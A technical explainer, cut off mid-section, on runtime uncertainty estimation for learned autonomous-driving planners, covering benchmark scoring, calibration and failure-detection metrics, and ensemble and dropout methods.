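# Runtime uncertainty estimation for learned planners without access to the true future

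## Why a planner cannot check its plan against the future while driving

A learned planner is a neural network trained to output the path a vehicle or robot should follow over the next few seconds. In a self-driving car, the output is usually a trajectory, a list of positions at fixed time steps up to a limit called the horizon, often four seconds ahead. Runtime uncertainty estimation means estimating, while the car is driving, how far to trust the trajectory it is about to follow. In testing, engineers can compare a plan with a recording of what happened next. That recording doesn't exist yet when the car is on the road, so the estimate has to be based on other information.

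Neural networks have steered cars since the late 1980s. ALVINN and later NVIDIA's PilotNet turned camera images directly into steering commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the move from those systems to planners that output a trajectory in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A trajectory is easier to inspect than a steering angle because software can check whether it would cause a collision or leave the road before a controller turns it into steering and throttle.

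### What goes in and what comes out

The benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024), built from recorded drives, has a fairly typical input format. The planner receives images from eight cameras, a point cloud merged from five lidar sensors (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), the car's speed and acceleration, and a route command (left, straight or right). It may also use three earlier frames, which cover the last second and a half. It must return a series of positions and headings for the next four seconds. Other planners receive a list of detected vehicles, pedestrians and map elements from a separate perception system instead of raw images.

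The simplest planners output a single trajectory. Scoring planners choose from a fixed set. Hydra-MDP, the scoring planner that *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) builds on, has 8,192 predefined trajectories. It predicts how the car would fare on each in terms of collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and time to collision, then picks the trajectory with the best combined score. Generative planners such as DiffusionDrive turn random noise into a trajectory, so running the network again with fresh noise gives another sample. Scores and samples are useful for estimating uncertainty because they contain information about alternative trajectories, which a single trajectory lacks.

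### Training by imitation

Most planners learn mainly by copying human drivers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the basic recipe as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is what the sensors recorded at some moment, $y_i$ is the path the human then drove, $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the output of the planner with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between that output and the human's path. For a planner that outputs one trajectory, the mismatch is usually the distance between planned and recorded positions.

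Distance from the human's path is a crude training signal. Yang and colleagues point out that two plans can be equally far from that path even though one of them brakes hard for no reason. The recorded path is also only one of several that a competent driver might have taken. At a turn across oncoming traffic, a driver may reasonably wait, creep forward or go. A network that minimises its distance to a mixture of these choices can learn an average that no human drove, such as stopping halfway across.

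Many planners therefore train on extra signals, such as a penalty for plans that overlap other road users. Scoring planners learn from an algorithm that grades each candidate trajectory. These signals still depend on a recording or simulation that continues past the moment of planning.

### Open loop and closed loop

Open-loop evaluation scores a plan on recorded data without executing it. The planner receives a frame from a human's drive and returns a plan, and the next frame comes from the recording regardless of where the plan would have taken the car. In closed-loop evaluation, the car executes its plans step by step, usually in a simulator, so each action changes the planner's next input. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes closed-loop simulation as the gold standard for assessing driving competence. *NAVSIM* is a compromise between the two. It queries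 the planner once, simulates the car following that fixed plan for four seconds, and replays all other road users as recorded.

Real driving is closed-loop, so errors accumulate. A car that drifts from the lane centre produces a camera view that is rare in human driving, so the planner has less relevant training data for its next plan, which may be worse. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes Ross and Bagnell's classic result that the total error of pure imitation can grow with the square of the number of steps. The usual remedy is the DAgger algorithm, in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into.

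*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be, even for ordinary turns at junctions. Four of the leading planners it tested produced successful plans for 86–95% of the turn samples in NAVSIM, under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same four completed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the planner and the simulator. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

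Checking the car's heading on the approach to a turn would have given little warning of the failures that Gao and colleagues observed. They started each planner from eight slightly different states before the same turn, and on many turns the planner passed from some states and failed from others. Ten metres before the junction, four in five starts pointed within 2° of the passing ones, and two in five of those still failed. The drives diverged inside the junction. Rotating the car by 4° at the entry, toward whichever side the planner handled worse, made one planner fail 3 of 17 turns that it otherwise passed, and another fail 14 of 44.

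### What becomes known, and when

A car is waiting to make an unprotected left turn, which means crossing oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car is 70 m from the crossing point and travelling at 50 km/h, so it will arrive in about five seconds if its speed stays constant. At 0 s, the planner outputs a four-second plan to turn immediately and be clear of the oncoming lane by the end.

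At 0 s, the car has only its sensor history. The plan works with a second to spare if the oncoming driver holds speed and arrives in five seconds, but that margin disappears if the driver accelerates enough to arrive in four.

Part of the answer arrives late. By 1 s the sensors have recorded where the oncoming car went during the first second, so a one-second forecast made at 0 s now has something to stand against. The four-second forecast has to wait until 4 s. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, build this delay into their error measure:

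$$R_t^{\tau} = \lVert Y_t - \hat{y}_{t-\tau}^{\tau} \rVert$$

At time step $t$, the car can compare the other road users' positions, $Y_t$, with the forecast of those positions made $\tau$ steps earlier, $\hat{y}_{t-\tau}^{\tau}$. This gives the error of the old forecast, but the car cannot compute the error of the forecast it makes at time $t$ until $\tau$ steps later. In the left turn, the error of a four-second forecast is known only after the car has crossed the oncoming lane or been hit. Using the old error as a guide to the new one assumes that conditions have not changed much in between. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not independent and identically distributed, and their formal guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead.

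The result of the car's own plan is also hard to isolate. Planners in closed-loop tests often replan ten times a second. At that rate, the car follows the plan made at 0 s for only a tenth of a second, and what has happened by 4 s is the combined result of forty plans.

If the car waits, nobody will ever observe whether going would have ended in a crash. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that each real episode unfolds under exactly one action, so the outcome of any other action goes unrecorded. To get correct answers, they therefore turned to the CARLA driving simulator, which can run the same world again with a different action.

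Zhang and colleagues used those reruns to test two world models, networks that generate a video of the future for a given action. Given only the history and an alternative action, the models could leave out events that had happened, such as a car emerging from a side street. This is a serious fault when reconstructing an accident afterwards, but it is unavoidable at 0 s, because the other car has not emerged yet and only a general forecast for the chosen action is possible.

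Even after the drive, a recording is weak evidence of what would have happened if the planner had acted differently. Zhang and colleagues limited their study to roughly the first second after a changed action, because other drivers need about that long to react. After that, the oncoming driver's recorded motion becomes a poor guide, since that driver would have responded to a car pulling out. Despite this error, *NAVSIM* keeps other road users unresponsive for the full four seconds. This makes testing on large datasets practical, but the score does not capture how drivers respond to each other during an unprotected turn.

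A dataset contains a human driver's path because a human was driving when it was recorded. A driverless car has no such path to compare against, so it can't measure how far its driving is from what a human would have done, even afterwards.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the standard distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself, such as how a fair coin will land, and no amount of study removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and the right data would reduce it. For example, someone may be as unsure whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about the coin, but they can look the word up in a dictionary.

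At the left turn, the oncoming driver may or may not slow down to let the car through. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because drivers do both in situations that look identical to the sensors, and more recordings would only help estimate the odds more precisely. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of epistemic uncertainty, in which a car crosses a passenger drop-off area, a type of scene absent from the training data. The planner produced a path that left the drivable area.

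When the car is free to delay, the distinction helps show whether waiting will reduce the uncertainty. Waiting two seconds at a junction often removes the aleatoric uncertainty, because the oncoming driver's choice becomes visible, but it does not make up for a planner's lack of training on drop-off areas.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra measurement can make an apparently random outcome predictable. For example, if a better camera picks up an oncoming car's turn signal, it becomes easier to predict where that car will go.

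"More data" is also ambiguous, as Young (2026) proves with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden bit decides the outcome in region B but has no influence in region A, and all the training data come from region A. More data from region A leave the uncertainty about region B at one full bit, while a single observation from region B removes it. Similarly, another million kilometres of motorway driving may teach a planner trained only on motorways nothing about unprotected turns. In a noisy version where a small share $\eta$ of the data comes from region B, Young shows that the number of samples needed grows as $1/\eta$.

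*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two-way split is too simple for machine learning and that researchers use it in incompatible ways. The terms are still useful for asking what would remove a given uncertainty, but a method described as measuring one kind may not actually measure it.

### Three quantities under one name

In work on planners, "uncertainty" can mean any of three quantities. The first is the expected distance between the plan and what a human would have done. The second is the probability that the plan ends in a collision or another violation, such as leaving the road. The third is how unfamiliar the scene is compared with the training data.

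*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines collision risk as the probability that the planned path overlaps another road user at any time within the horizon. The paper notes that when a planner predicts several possible paths for another road user, each with a probability, the resulting uncertainty reflects ambiguity about that road user's path and does not measure collision risk. A car ahead that may turn off left or right is hard to predict, but it poses little danger if both paths stay clear of the planned one. The planner's own choice can also be ambiguous without adding danger, as when there are two safe ways round an obstacle.

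In a left turn, a plan's distance from what the human driver did can be a poor measure of its safety. Suppose the human in a recording waited, and the planner goes through a ten-second gap. By the end of the plan the two are perhaps 15 m apart, but nothing bad has happened. Now suppose the human went, and the planner follows almost the same line but 30 cm wider, where it hits a parked van. Gao and colleagues found failures that depended on deviations of this size. Rotating each plan by the car's heading error, a median of 0.7°, rescued 7 of 10 failed turns by one planner. Over a 20 m path, 0.7° amounts to about 25 cm.

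Familiarity doesn't guarantee safety either. The training data in Wang and colleagues' experiments included left turns in dense traffic, yet in one such scene a planner's chosen trajectory and its alternatives all led to a collision. Conversely, an empty junction with odd road markings may be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to handle.

Researchers disagree about how to classify unfamiliar scenes in which nothing goes wrong. Wang and colleagues class them as unsafe. Their system flagged 90.5% of the cases they counted as potentially unsafe, and 10.7 of those percentage points were unfamiliar scenes without any driving violation. Xiong and colleagues argue for judging a monitor by whether it catches wrong outputs, since unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. A cautious operator may well want an alarm in any unfamiliar scene, but Xiong and colleagues'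 criterion is a better test of whether a score predicts failures, because counting every unfamiliar scene as unsafe automatically rewards a detector of unfamiliar scenes.

Whichever quantity an engineer is after, its true value is missing at the moment of planning. The available substitutes are:

- other models trained for the same task
- the planner's own outputs
- the training data
- a second network that predicts the planner's errors
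- earlier plans

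## Scoring plans and uncertainty estimates against recorded outcomes

Engineers test all these substitutes on recorded drives. They score each plan against the recording, then check whether the uncertainty score was high for the plans that scored badly. If the plan score is a poor measure of driving quality, a monitor could predict it perfectly and still miss dangerous plans.

### Distance from the recorded path

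The simplest scores measure how far the plan is from the path the human drove. Let $p_t$ be the recorded position at time step $t$, $\hat{p}_t$ the planned position, and $T$ the number of steps in the horizon. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T \rVert$$

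When a network outputs several candidate trajectories, researchers often report only the ADE of the best one, called minADE. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) use the best of five in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*. Picking the best candidate requires the recording, so minADE can be low even if the car would have followed one of the other four.

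Some networks output a probability distribution over paths. The usual score for these is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the network gave the recorded path $y$ a high probability density, given the sensor input $o$:

$$\text{NLL} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid o)$$

For a single position and a round Gaussian distribution with spread $\sigma$, this becomes

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{\lVert p - \hat{p} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + 2\log\sigma + \log 2\pi$$

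Negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalises unjustified confidence, which average displacement error (ADE) does not measure. A 2 m miss gives an NLL of 3.8 if the spread was 1 m, but about 98 if the spread was 14 cm. Shah and colleagues tested a crude forecaster that assumes every road user will hold its speed and heading, with a fixed spread of about 14 cm. Over eight seconds, it had the lowest minADE of the three forecasters they compared, at 3.9 m, but its average NLL was 1,720, against 3.3 and 2.0 for the two learned forecasters.

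As with the parked van in the left turn, ADE and FDE can rank a dangerous plan above a safe one. Suppose a car is approaching a fork at 10 m/s, where the road splits around a concrete divider and both branches lead to the destination. The human in the recording went left. Plan A goes right. Plan B goes left but turns too gently. All three cover the same distance forwards, so only their sideways positions differ:

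| Time | Human (m to the left) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan A's error (m) | Plan B's error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 s | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 s | 3 | −3 | 2.2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 4 s | 5 | −5 | 3.8 | 10 | 1.2 |

Plan A has an ADE of 4.5 m and an FDE of 10 m, while Plan B has an ADE of 0.55 m and an FDE of 1.2 m. Suppose the car is 1.8 m wide and the divider, three seconds ahead, extends 1.5 m to either side of the original line. The human cleared the divider by 60 cm, and Plan A clears it by the same margin on the other side. Plan B hits it, with the right side of the car overlapping the concrete by 20 cm.

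### Collision labels and the PDM score

A collision label records whether the car would have hit another road user if it had followed the plan. The label is 1 if the car's outline at any planned position overlaps the recorded outline of another road user at the same moment, and 0 otherwise. *NAVSIM* excludes overlaps that are not the planner's fault, such as when another vehicle runs into the stationary car.

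The PDM score used in *NAVSIM* combines collisions with other aspects of driving. From the simulated four-second drive, the software computes five subscores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
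- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- EP (ego progress) is the car's progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner estimates it could safely make.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any point, the car would hit another road user within a second by holding its speed and heading.
- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within set limits.

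Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, one serious violation reduces the score to 0. At the fork, Plan B leaves the drivable area and gets 0, while Plan A gets 1 if it earns full marks for progress, margins and comfort. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress but passes too close to another car gets $(5 \times 0.8 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.5$.

The formula applies to one scene at a time, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to subscores averaged over a dataset. For example, suppose the car hits a pedestrian in one scene and leaves the road in another, with every other subscore perfect. Both scenes score 0, so the true average is 0. Averaging the subscores first gives NC = 0.5 and DAC = 0.5, and the formula then returns 0.25.

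### How well offline scores track driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator. They measured each network's steering error on recorded images, then let it drive 25 trips. In a town and weather absent from the training data, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. They calculated this after dropping the half of the models with the worst offline scores, which tends to lower a correlation. Even so, models with similar average errors can drive very differently. One such model crashed on every trip, while another completed most of them. The one that crashed made brief, large mistakes in turns, which barely affected its average error.

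Classifying steering as left, straight or right and counting disagreements raised the correlation to 0.65. Keeping squared error but adding images from two cameras angled to the sides raised it to 0.77. Codevilla and colleagues conclude that test data should include situations away from the expert's path, since a car has to recover from its own errors.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison under harder conditions in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*. They tested 82 variants of a planner called TransFuser on Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. The variants differed in network size, sensors, training time and the amount of random disturbance inside the network. They judged driving by CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by an infraction penalty and averages the result over routes. The left/straight/right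 measure, which had done best in 2018 on single-camera data, had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score. Another measure from 2018, the share of frames with a steering error above 10% of the expert's steering angle, had a correlation of 0.56.

The PDM score did better in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, which compares published results for different planners. Across eight planners, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score on Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark. Displacement error had no significant correlation with the driving score across seven planners. The progress subscore alone had a correlation of 0.83. The collision subscore alone had a correlation of 0.45, partly because nearly all the planners avoided collisions in at least 98% of scenes. SafeDrive, which had the best collision subscore, ranked third on the PDM score but fifth in closed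 loop, where slow driving is penalized.

Aich and colleagues found a much weaker relationship for the PDM score, but they compared variants of a single design, while the other study compared separate designs from several years of research. Newer designs tend to improve on every benchmark at once, which could account for some of the 0.90, and eight planners is a small sample.

Likelihood may be more informative than distance when a planner uses the whole distribution. Shah and colleagues ran the same planner with each of their forecasters in closed loop, with an eight-second horizon. Of the two learned forecasters, the one with the larger minADE but lower NLL gave the better driving score, 0.79 against 0.55. They take this as evidence that the quality of the distribution matters more than point accuracy. But the constant-velocity forecaster scored 0.72 despite its very poor NLL, so NLL alone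 can't explain the driving scores.

All of these results compare one planner or forecaster with another. A runtime monitor has to distinguish good plans from bad ones made by the same planner, and a metric that ranks planners correctly may not help much with that.

### Weighting errors by uncertainty

Aich and colleagues suspected that planners fail mostly in the rare frames where they are uncertain, while ordinary averages are dominated by uneventful driving. Their uncertainty-weighted error (UWE) gives uncertain frames more weight:

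$$\text{UWE} = \sum_{m=1}^{n} \beta_m \, \mathbb{E}_{(o_i,a_i)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,u_i^{\gamma}\, \mathcal{L}_m(a_i, \pi_\theta(o_i))\,\big], \qquad u_i = \text{Var}\big(\{\pi_{\theta_k}(o_i)\}_{k=1}^{K}\big)$$

The planner runs $K$ times on each recorded frame $i$, with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The variance of the outputs is the uncertainty score $u_i$. The weighted error for each frame is $u_i^\gamma \mathcal{L}_m$, where $\gamma$ controls how strongly uncertainty counts and $\mathcal{L}_m$ is an ordinary error, such as the absolute difference between the planner's action and the recorded action $a_i$. The overall score is the sum of $n$ such errors, each averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and multiplied by a weight $\beta_m$.

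UWE's correlation with the driving score was 0.69, 0.08 (about 13%) higher than that of the best earlier metric. Using several separately trained networks to measure the variance raised the correlation to 0.80. The weights $\beta_m$ are tuned, so some of the gain may come from extra flexibility.

In a further test, Aich and colleagues used the uncertainty scores from a single network to weight the errors of all 82 variants. The correlation was 0.67 with a network trained for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and 0.73 with one trained for 40. So the weights don't need to reflect each planner's own uncertainty, and the weighting seems to work mainly by picking out difficult frames.

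Tests on small real vehicles gave mixed results. On an indoor course with traffic lights and moving toys as obstacles, uncertainty-weighted action error had the highest correlation with all five measures of driving. Outdoors, a radio-controlled car with a camera and computer drove longer routes across an uneven pedestrian plaza, with five turns and three pedestrian crossings. There, the weighted error best predicted whether the car finished the route, but plain action error better predicted the driving score.

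UWE can't serve as a runtime monitor. A car can compute the uncertainty score $u_i$ while driving, but $\mathcal{L}_m$ requires the recorded action $a_i$, which isn't available then. UWE can be used to estimate how well a planner will drive in general, but not to judge a plan it has just made.

### Grading an uncertainty score

Engineers need test plans with known outcomes to grade $u_i$ or any other uncertainty score. Suppose there are five such plans, and a plan counts as a failure if its ADE is above 1.5 m. Any other failure criterion, such as a collision, would work the same way.

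| Plan | Uncertainty score | ADE (m) | Failure | Mean ADE after replacing this plan and all above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | no | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 6.0 | yes | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.0 | yes | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | no | 0 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success:

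$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{failure}} > u_{\text{success}})$$

Two failures and three successes give six pairs to compare. Plan 2 ranks above plans 3 and 5, and plan 4 ranks above plan 5. That makes three correct pairs out of six, so the AUROC is 50%, no better than chance.

Once an alarm threshold is set, recall is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are real failures. At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor flags plans 1 and 2 and catches one of the two failures, so recall and precision are both 50%. Engineers often fix the recall they need and report the precision at that recall. Average precision summarises all thresholds by averaging the precision at the rank of each failure. Here it is $(1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.5$, compared with a base rate of 0.4.

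The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of good plans that trigger false alarms when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of failures. With only two failures, that means catching both, so the threshold has to drop to 0.3. Two of the three good plans then trigger false alarms, a rate of 67%. This measure is useful for safety work because AUROC can be high even if the last few failures are very hard to catch.

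These measures depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change them. Calibration depends on the values. If a calibrated monitor gives many plans a 10% chance of collision, about 10% of them should collide. Expected calibration error measures the gap between stated and observed frequencies. A monitor that always outputs the base rate is perfectly calibrated but can't separate good plans from bad ones. Calibration still matters when a planner acts on the values. When Shah and colleagues multiplied their better forecaster's predicted variances by five, the closed-loop score fell from 0.73 to 0.64.

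The retention curve takes the size of each error into account. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) use it to measure how the mean error would change if a system could ask for help when uncertain. They rank the predictions by uncertainty, replace the most uncertain one with the recorded answer so that its error becomes zero, and recompute the mean error over the whole dataset. They repeat this down the ranking and plot the mean error against the share of predictions kept.

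In the example, the mean ADE starts at 2.0 m. Replacing plan 1 lowers it only to 1.8 m, but replacing plan 2 brings it down to 0.6 m. The last column of the table gives the rest of the curve. Joining the points with straight lines, each step 0.2 wide, gives an area of

$$0.2 \times \left(\tfrac{2.0}{2} + 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 + \tfrac{0}{2}\right) = 0.8$$

A smaller area is better. A random order would give an area of 1.0 on average, and a perfect order, with the largest errors first, would give 0.5. The score is therefore 40% of the way from random to perfect, although its AUROC was at chance. AUROC weights the 6 m and 2 m failures equally, while the area under the retention curve shrinks more when the 6 m failure is ranked near the top than when the 2 m failure is.

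*Shifts 2.0* (2022) explains that the area depends on prediction accuracy and ranking quality. If another planner had errors half as large and a random uncertainty score, its expected area would be 0.5, below 0.8. Comparing areas across planners can therefore favor a useless score, unless each area is reported with that planner's baselines for random and perfect rankings.

Malinin and colleagues trained networks on dry-weather drives in Moscow to forecast the movement of other vehicles over five seconds, and tested them partly on drives in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. One group of five networks had a mean error of 65.2 on a version of negative log-likelihood and a retention area of 10.6. Another had a lower mean error, 56.7, but a larger retention area, 15.2. Random rankings would have given retention areas of about half the mean error, or 33 and 28, so the less accurate group's uncertainty estimates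 were much better at ranking its errors.

The same scores barely distinguished familiar conditions from new ones, with an AUROC of 51–53%. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) still uses AUROC on the Shifts data to evaluate detection of new conditions. This is a reasonable test of a novelty detector, but Malinin and colleagues' result shows that a score can fail it and still identify large errors well.

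The retention curve is also computed as if help were always available and correct. A human who has to take over a moving car at short notice may react too late or make the wrong decision.

### Why rare failures make accuracy misleading

Sima and colleagues tested several uncertainty scores on NAVSIM frames, of which 15.6% were failures. Their best detector caught 62.8% of the failures and classified 73.6% of all frames correctly, compared with 84.4% for a monitor that never raises an alarm.

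Most frames are successes, so even a moderate false alarm rate produces many errors and lowers the detector's accuracy. In 1,000 frames, 156 would be failures, of which the detector would catch 98 and miss 58. An accuracy of 73.6% means 264 errors in total, so the other 206 must be false alarms. The detector would therefore flag about 24% of the successful frames, and only about one alarm in three would be real.

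Sima and colleagues define failure as a PDM score of 0 and count failures in 15.6% of frames. That rate is hard to reconcile with the planner's reported average of 90.3 out of 100, because a planner that scored 0 that often could average at most 84.4. They may have counted failures more broadly or used a harder set of frames. The argument about accuracy holds either way, but the 15.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often the planner fails.

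The true rate on the road is probably much lower. *NAVSIM* deliberately removes easy frames, including those where simply holding speed and heading scores above 0.8. This cuts the average score of that simple strategy from 79% to 22%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false positive rate. With $r = 0.628$ and $f = 0.244$, precision falls from 32% at the benchmark's base rate to 2.5% if one plan in 100 fails, and to about 0.3% if one in 1,000 fails. The AUROC would be the same in all three cases. To judge whether a monitor is usable, engineers therefore need its recall and either its precision or its false alarms per hour at a realistic base rate.

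### What recorded futures are still used for

Engineers use recorded futures in three ways before the car goes into service.

Recorded outcomes can be used to train a second network to predict the planner's error from information available when the plan is made. The training target is the planner's measured error on past recordings.

Engineers also use recordings to calibrate uncertainty scores. A score of 0.7 has no fixed meaning, so they compute scores for held-out plans with known outcomes and choose a threshold that catches enough failures or keeps false alarms tolerable. Conformal methods choose this threshold with a stated error rate.

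Finally, engineers should grade the finished monitor on recordings from drives that they did not use for training or calibration. Splitting individual frames at random is not enough, because two frames half a second apart are nearly identical. *S2Planner* recommends keeping whole driving logs separate when splitting NAVSIM's training data, and the same precaution makes sense for monitors. If engineers retrain the planner, they can reuse the recordings, but they have to score the new plans and grade the monitor again, because different plans may fail.

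## Disagreement among several trained models

Several networks trained on the same recordings, each from different random starting weights, give similar outputs in situations that the recordings cover well, because training penalises departures from the many recorded examples. Where examples are scarce or absent, training barely constrains the outputs, so they depend on chance factors such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

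Suppose the recordings contain only bends of up to 30°, where drivers start from 50 km/h and slow down by 0.5 km/h per degree. Two networks match every training example, but for sharper bends, one keeps reducing the speed at the same rate and the other keeps the speed for a 30° bend. At a 90° bend, the first plans to drive at 5 km/h and the second at 35 km/h. The car can compute this gap of 30 km/h before it reaches the bend, without knowing the right speed. But the gap doesn't show which network is right, or whether either is.

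### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned this idea into a standard method:

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution, such as a mean and a variance for each future position. Train it with a loss such as negative log-likelihood.
2. Train $M$ copies separately, each from new random weights and with the data in a new random order.
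3. At runtime, run all the copies on the same input and average their distributions.

If member $m$ of the ensemble predicts a position with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

The left-hand sum is the average uncertainty that the members predict, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The right-hand sum is their disagreement, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For example, suppose two planners place the car 0 m and 2 m left of the lane centre after four seconds, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The average predicted variance is 0.25 m², the disagreement is 1 m², and the total is 1.25 m².

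The combined mean in this example is 1 m, a position that neither planner proposed. If the two planners pass an obstacle on opposite sides, the average plan leads into it. An ensemble of planners therefore needs a rule for choosing a plan as well as a measure of disagreement.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout produces variation with less training because it needs only one network. At each training step, it switches off a random share of the network's units so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable dropout after training. Monte Carlo dropout, which also supplied the weights in uncertainty-weighted error, leaves it on and uses the variance over repeated runs as the uncertainty score.

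*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives a theoretical justification for estimating uncertainty from random dropout passes. Bayesian inference keeps a probability distribution over all the weights that could explain the data, instead of a single set, but this usually takes too much computation for a large network. The paper shows that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, so each random pass acts roughly like a draw from that distribution.

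All the draws are thinned copies of one trained network, which limits how much they can differ. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that image classifiers trained from different starting weights differ more in their predictions than networks sampled around a single trained solution. On this evidence, separately trained models should reveal more of the uncertainty that the training data leave unresolved.

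### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

When a planner chooses among a few manoeuvres, entropy can replace variance. The entropy of a set of probabilities, $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$, is 0 bits when one option is certain and 1 bit when two options are equally likely. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

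Expected entropy is high when individual members' predictions are uncertain, while mutual information is high when their predictions are confident but contradict each other. Mutual information measures how much one would learn about the predicted manoeuvre by finding out which member to trust.

Suppose two networks each give a probability of going at the unprotected left turn, as opposed to waiting:

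| | Network A | Network B | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ambiguity | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Contradiction | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction and total entropy are identical in both rows. In the shared ambiguity row, both networks have learned that human drivers do either. In the other row, the networks have learned different things, which suggests that the data were not enough to determine what drivers do.

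The best measure of uncertainty depends on the purpose. Malinin and colleagues compared mutual information with total entropy in a weather classification task, using ensembles of decision trees. Mutual information was better at distinguishing familiar from shifted data, with an AUROC of 83% compared with 67% for total entropy. Total entropy was slightly better at detecting wrong predictions, which makes sense because a prediction can be wrong through ambiguity alone.

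The split works only if each member represents the alternatives. Suppose five planners each output a single trajectory, and three pass an obstacle on the left while two pass it on the right. Their disagreement is large even if all five plans are safe. The entropy of a mixture of trajectory distributions also generally has no simple formula, so methods for planners often use a variance instead.

### Robust imitative planning

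*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) uses an ensemble to detect unfamiliar scenes and to choose a plan in them. In its method, robust imitative planning (RIP), each model in the ensemble scores how plausible a plan would be for an expert driver.

Each member $k$ is a network that predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next position, given the sensor input $o$ and the positions so far. Adding up the log densities gives a score for a whole plan $y$:

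$$\log q_k(y \mid o) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \mathcal{N}\big(y_t;\, \mu_k(y_{<t}, o),\, \Sigma_k(y_{<t}, o)\big)$$

The score is high if the plan resembles what experts did in the training data, as that member has learned it. The uncertainty score is the variance of these values across members:

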